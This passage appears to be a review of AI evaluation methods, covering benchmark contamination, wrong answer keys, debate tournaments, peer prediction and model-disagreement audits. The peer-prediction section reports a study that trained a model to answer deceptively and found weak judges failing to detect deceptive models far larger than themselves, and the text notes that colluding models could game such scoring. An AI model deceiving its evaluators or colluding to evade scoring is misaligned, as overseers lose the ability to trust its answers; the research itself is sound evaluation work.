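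Accuracy doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models that all scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro. Any two of them gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions. Such disagreements can affect the results of research that uses models to label data. When eight models graded pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, the programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. The original human grades gave an estimate of 0.44.

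Yang and Wang also simulated a drug trial in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random mistakes led to an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy, whose mistakes depended on which drug the patient had received, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Researchers could find a sign of this difference by comparing the two labellers' labels, but not from their nearly identical accuracy scores.

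### Contamination, saturation and wrong keys

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, has 500 problems from real software projects. Software tests take the place of an answer key, and a model solves a problem only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers screened the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

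One reason is that many of the tests are wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500), more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably.

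The other reason is contamination: models have seen the questions or answers in training. Given a problem's ID and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact human fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix from the ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concludes that such gains increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

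Contamination can affect response comparisons, because two models that have memorised the same answer will agree. But the method works on new or private prompts as soon as someone writes them, since it doesn't need an answer key.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that average accuracy has reached at least 99% on one widely used collection of safety tests. Scores on these tests differed by only 1.1 percentage points within the Gemma 3 family, but on newly generated harmful prompts, the smallest model gave safe responses 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%.

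Wrong answer keys can also go unnoticed when benchmark scores are saturated. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from fifteen older benchmarks. Of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. One of the removed problems puts cows in ten stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

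Some failures were the models' own mistakes, though. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. A developer who blamed the last few lost points on bad questions would have missed this mistake.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that the remedy for poor benchmarks is more task-specific testing. They cite Air Canada, which a court held liable after its chatbot promised a bereavement discount that didn't exist. No general benchmark would have predicted this, but a test written from the airline's policy could have caught it. Comparing two chatbots' answers would reveal the false promise only if one of them didn't make it.

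### Ranking models by debate

Debate can rank models as well as settle a single conflict. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) held a tournament among nine models, from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4. They wrote 25 topics, such as "Can alternative energy effectively replace fossil fuels?" Each pair of models debated every topic twice, swapping sides and speaking order. GPT-4 judged the debates on criteria that included clarity, factuality and coherence. A model won a topic only if it won both debates.

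The researchers compared their debate ranking of nine models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They used the normalised Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, completely reversed ones have a distance of 1, and random ones average 0.5. The debate ranking and the Chatbot Arena ranking disagreed on the order of three of the 36 pairs, a distance of 0.083.

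The agreement is close, but the models differed so much in ability that most pairs were easy to rank. GPT-4 beat Vicuna 7B on 24 topics and lost on none. The ranking of closer pairs depended on very few topics. Llama 2 70B beat Mixtral 8x7B on two topics, lost on one and drew on the other 22.

GPT-4 was also both the judge and the winner, though a partial check suggests that favouritism didn't decide the outcome. When Llama 3 70B judged Llama 2 13B's debates, GPT-4 still beat Llama 2 13B by 21 topics to none, and only the result against Mixtral changed. Three students each read the 50 debates between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81% of the time. But *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues) compared LLM judges with people on over 600 debate speeches and found that the LLMs' overall judging behaviour differed substantially from people's.

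The tournament's agreement with Chatbot Arena shows that its results match people's preferences, but not that the winners are more truthful. Most of the topics have no single correct answer, and Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can win by convincing the judge that it is factual. They reply that users choose chatbots largely for persuasiveness. The method also needs some setup, since people wrote both the topics and the criteria.

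A good ranking of models doesn't require reliable verdicts on individual items. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three LLM judges ranked 14 models almost identically (rank correlations of 0.97–0.98), although they agreed only moderately on individual items (kappa of 0.53–0.64). Using many items cancels out random mistakes but doesn't remove favouritism. One of the judges, gpt-oss 120B, ranked itself two places higher than the other judges did.

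### Debates built from benchmark questions

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turned 50 MMLU-Pro questions into debates. The multiple-choice options were removed, and one model was given the official answer to defend. The other model was told this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, saw only the question and the debate. After at least two rounds, it could name a winner or ask for another round. If there was no winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer won. Each of the eleven models debated every other model in both roles, which made 5,500 debates.

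| Model | Accuracy on the 50 questions | Debates won (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 395 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

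The two rankings order 7 of 55 pairs differently, a Kendall distance of 0.13. Cao and Zhao attribute the differences to reasoning skills that accuracy doesn't capture. Some of the differences may be noise, because each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points and a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, to see whether memorising the answers would help it in debates.

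| Test | Original model | Trained on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 50 questions | 50% | 82% |
| Wins against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer | 22% | 26% |
| Wins against DeepSeek V3 when attacking it | 12% | 6% |
| Wins against the original model, both roles | – | 46% |

Cao and Zhao conclude that the trained copy debated worse. The evidence for a decline is weak, because the drop from 12% to 6% was only from six wins to three, and 46 wins in 100 debates is compatible with equal ability. But the 32-point gain in accuracy clearly brought no comparable gain in debates, largely because of the debate format. The defender receives the official answer anyway, and knowing it does little to help a model that has to argue against it.

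Six of seven judges, including the trained copy of Llama, ranked four debaters in the same order. The seventh, Mistral 7B, often failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the program kept recording a win for the official answer.

Cao and Zhao suggest that debates could measure even superhuman models, since there is always a stronger opponent to beat. But if the official answer is right, half of each model's debates reward it for making a wrong answer convincing. Cao and Zhao think persuasion matters less on difficult technical questions. It also seems possible that it matters more, because a judge is least able to check arguments on those questions.

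### Peer prediction and peer grading

Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third model, the "expert", which may be small and weak. For each pair of answers, the expert estimates the probability of the target answer A_t before and after reading the source answer A_s. The source's score is

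S_s = Σ_t [ln P(A_t | A_s) − ln P(A_t)],

with a further sum over experts if there are several. Suppose the expert gives the target answer a probability of 0.2 at first. If reading one model's answer raises this to 0.6, that model scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If another model's answer lowers it to 0.1, that model scores −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when all participants have the same prior beliefs about how answers are distributed, none can gain by lying while the rest are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, this still holds approximately as long as the pool of models is large and varied enough.

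In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. Judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Scoring two models on 37,000 questions with peer prediction took 20–80 GPU hours, compared with 10–30 for a judge scoring one model.

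The proof is about whether models answer honestly, not whether their answers are true. If most models sincerely believe that a ship sank in 1911, an honest answer of "1911" helps to predict what the others will say, and the one correct answer of "1912" may not. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can help an expert foresee others' mistakes. This is plausible for a maths problem where a particular mistake is easy to make, but less so for a date. The scores are also relative, so they can show that one model is better than another but not how accurate either is. The proof also doesn't cover models that collude.

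Models can also grade one another. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has each model rank a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) has models write the test as well. Each model writes paragraphs with blanks that can be filled in different ways to describe different subjects accurately. For instance, "a [navigator] moves through a [space]" can describe a bacterium in a chemical environment or a climber on a mountain. The other models rate the results for factual accuracy and several other qualities.

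Without a key, the method has to work out which judges to trust. It subtracts each judge's average rating, then approximates what remains as

rating of text j by judge s ≈ σ · u_s · v_j,

where u_s is the judge's competence, v_j is the text's accuracy and σ sets the scale. If one judge rates two texts 2 points above and below its average, a second rates them 1 point above and below, and a third rates them equally, their competences are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. This assumes that judges who agree with one another do so because they are right.

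Across twelve models, the final scores had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. This is impressive for a method with no answer key, but the models varied widely in size, and general ability tends to raise scores on most tests. Four of the five models on the council that issues the official ratings are versions of Claude, as is the model that wrote the reference text. If related models share tastes or misconceptions, responses that reflect them will get higher ratings.

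Models from different companies can share tastes that people don't. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed by 0.203 more than chance, compared with 0.040 for two human readers.

### Using disagreement to build and correct benchmarks

Disagreement can show which questions are worth labelling or keeping. If a share p of models passes an item, Deniz and colleagues score how well it separates them as p(1 − p), which is highest (0.25) when half pass and 0 when all pass or all fail. They generate safety prompts, favour those with high scores, and take the labels from outside sources. Model rankings on the old safety tests and on the new prompts were almost unrelated, with about half of all model pairs reversed. Two of the nine old tests measured offensive language rather than willingness to refuse harmful requests. Without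 those two, only about one pair in six was reversed.

*DISCO* (2025) keeps only the questions on which models disagree most and uses a model's answers to them to predict its score on the full benchmark. On MMLU, this cut the computation needed for an evaluation by 99.3%, with an error of 1.07 percentage points.

Disagreement also helps find wrong answer keys. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. This misses a wrong key if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, so they describe their error counts as a lower bound.

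A stricter rule flags a question only when all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to three models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images, and flagged 134 (8.9%). The researchers call these only candidates, because the models also share errors. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions.

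*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for only one. Another was ambiguous.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, also use the models' ability. They analysed 114 models' answers to almost 21,000 questions. If a key is right, stronger models should match it more often, and if it is wrong, they should match it less often. Their model of the probability of matching the key is

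P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how steeply P changes with ability, c is the value it approaches for very weak models, and d the value for very strong ones. They fit the curve twice for each question, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, the key is suspect.

| How the method ranks suspect keys | Wrong keys among the top 200 |
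|---|---|
| Comparing the fits with d = 0 and d = 1 | 95.0% |
| Share of the ten strongest models that reject the key | 91.5% |
| Share of all models that reject the key | 73.5% |

Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key works nearly as well and needs no curve fitting. All three figures may be too high. Land and Bikel decided which keys were wrong by having GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models, so a correct key would be counted as wrong if strong models shared an error.

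People should make the final decision on each corrected label. Otherwise the new answer key could record the models' majority view, and the benchmark could no longer be used to find errors the models share. For its corrected benchmark on word meanings, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used models only to suggest labels for review, and independent experts then decided under a fixed rule.

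Once people have found the wrong answer keys, they can use them to look for contamination, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer unless it has learned that answer. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it was either trained on the benchmarks or over-optimised for them.

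Corrected keys also help conflict detectors, which need labelled answers to set thresholds. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong on 50 others that the model gets right. Grading against the key would then show 90 errors. A perfect detector would flag only the 40 real ones, so it would seem to catch 44% of errors. Someone might then lower its threshold and create false alarms.

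| Method | Cost | Coverage | Blind spots | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with an answer key | Expensive to write and check, cheap to reuse | Questions that people can answer or test | Wrong keys, and anything outside the fixed questions | Easy once the questions are public |
| Comparing responses | Extra responses and comparisons, but no labels | Any prompt for which a comparison method works | Errors that all the responses share | Easy if training rewards agreement |
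| Debate tournament | High: 5,500 debates for eleven models | Open topics or existing benchmark questions | False answers that persuade the judge | Possible by learning the judge's habits |
| Peer prediction | Somewhat more than an LLM judge | Questions that several models answer | Shared false beliefs, and absolute accuracy | Hard for one model alone, but perhaps possible for a group that colludes |
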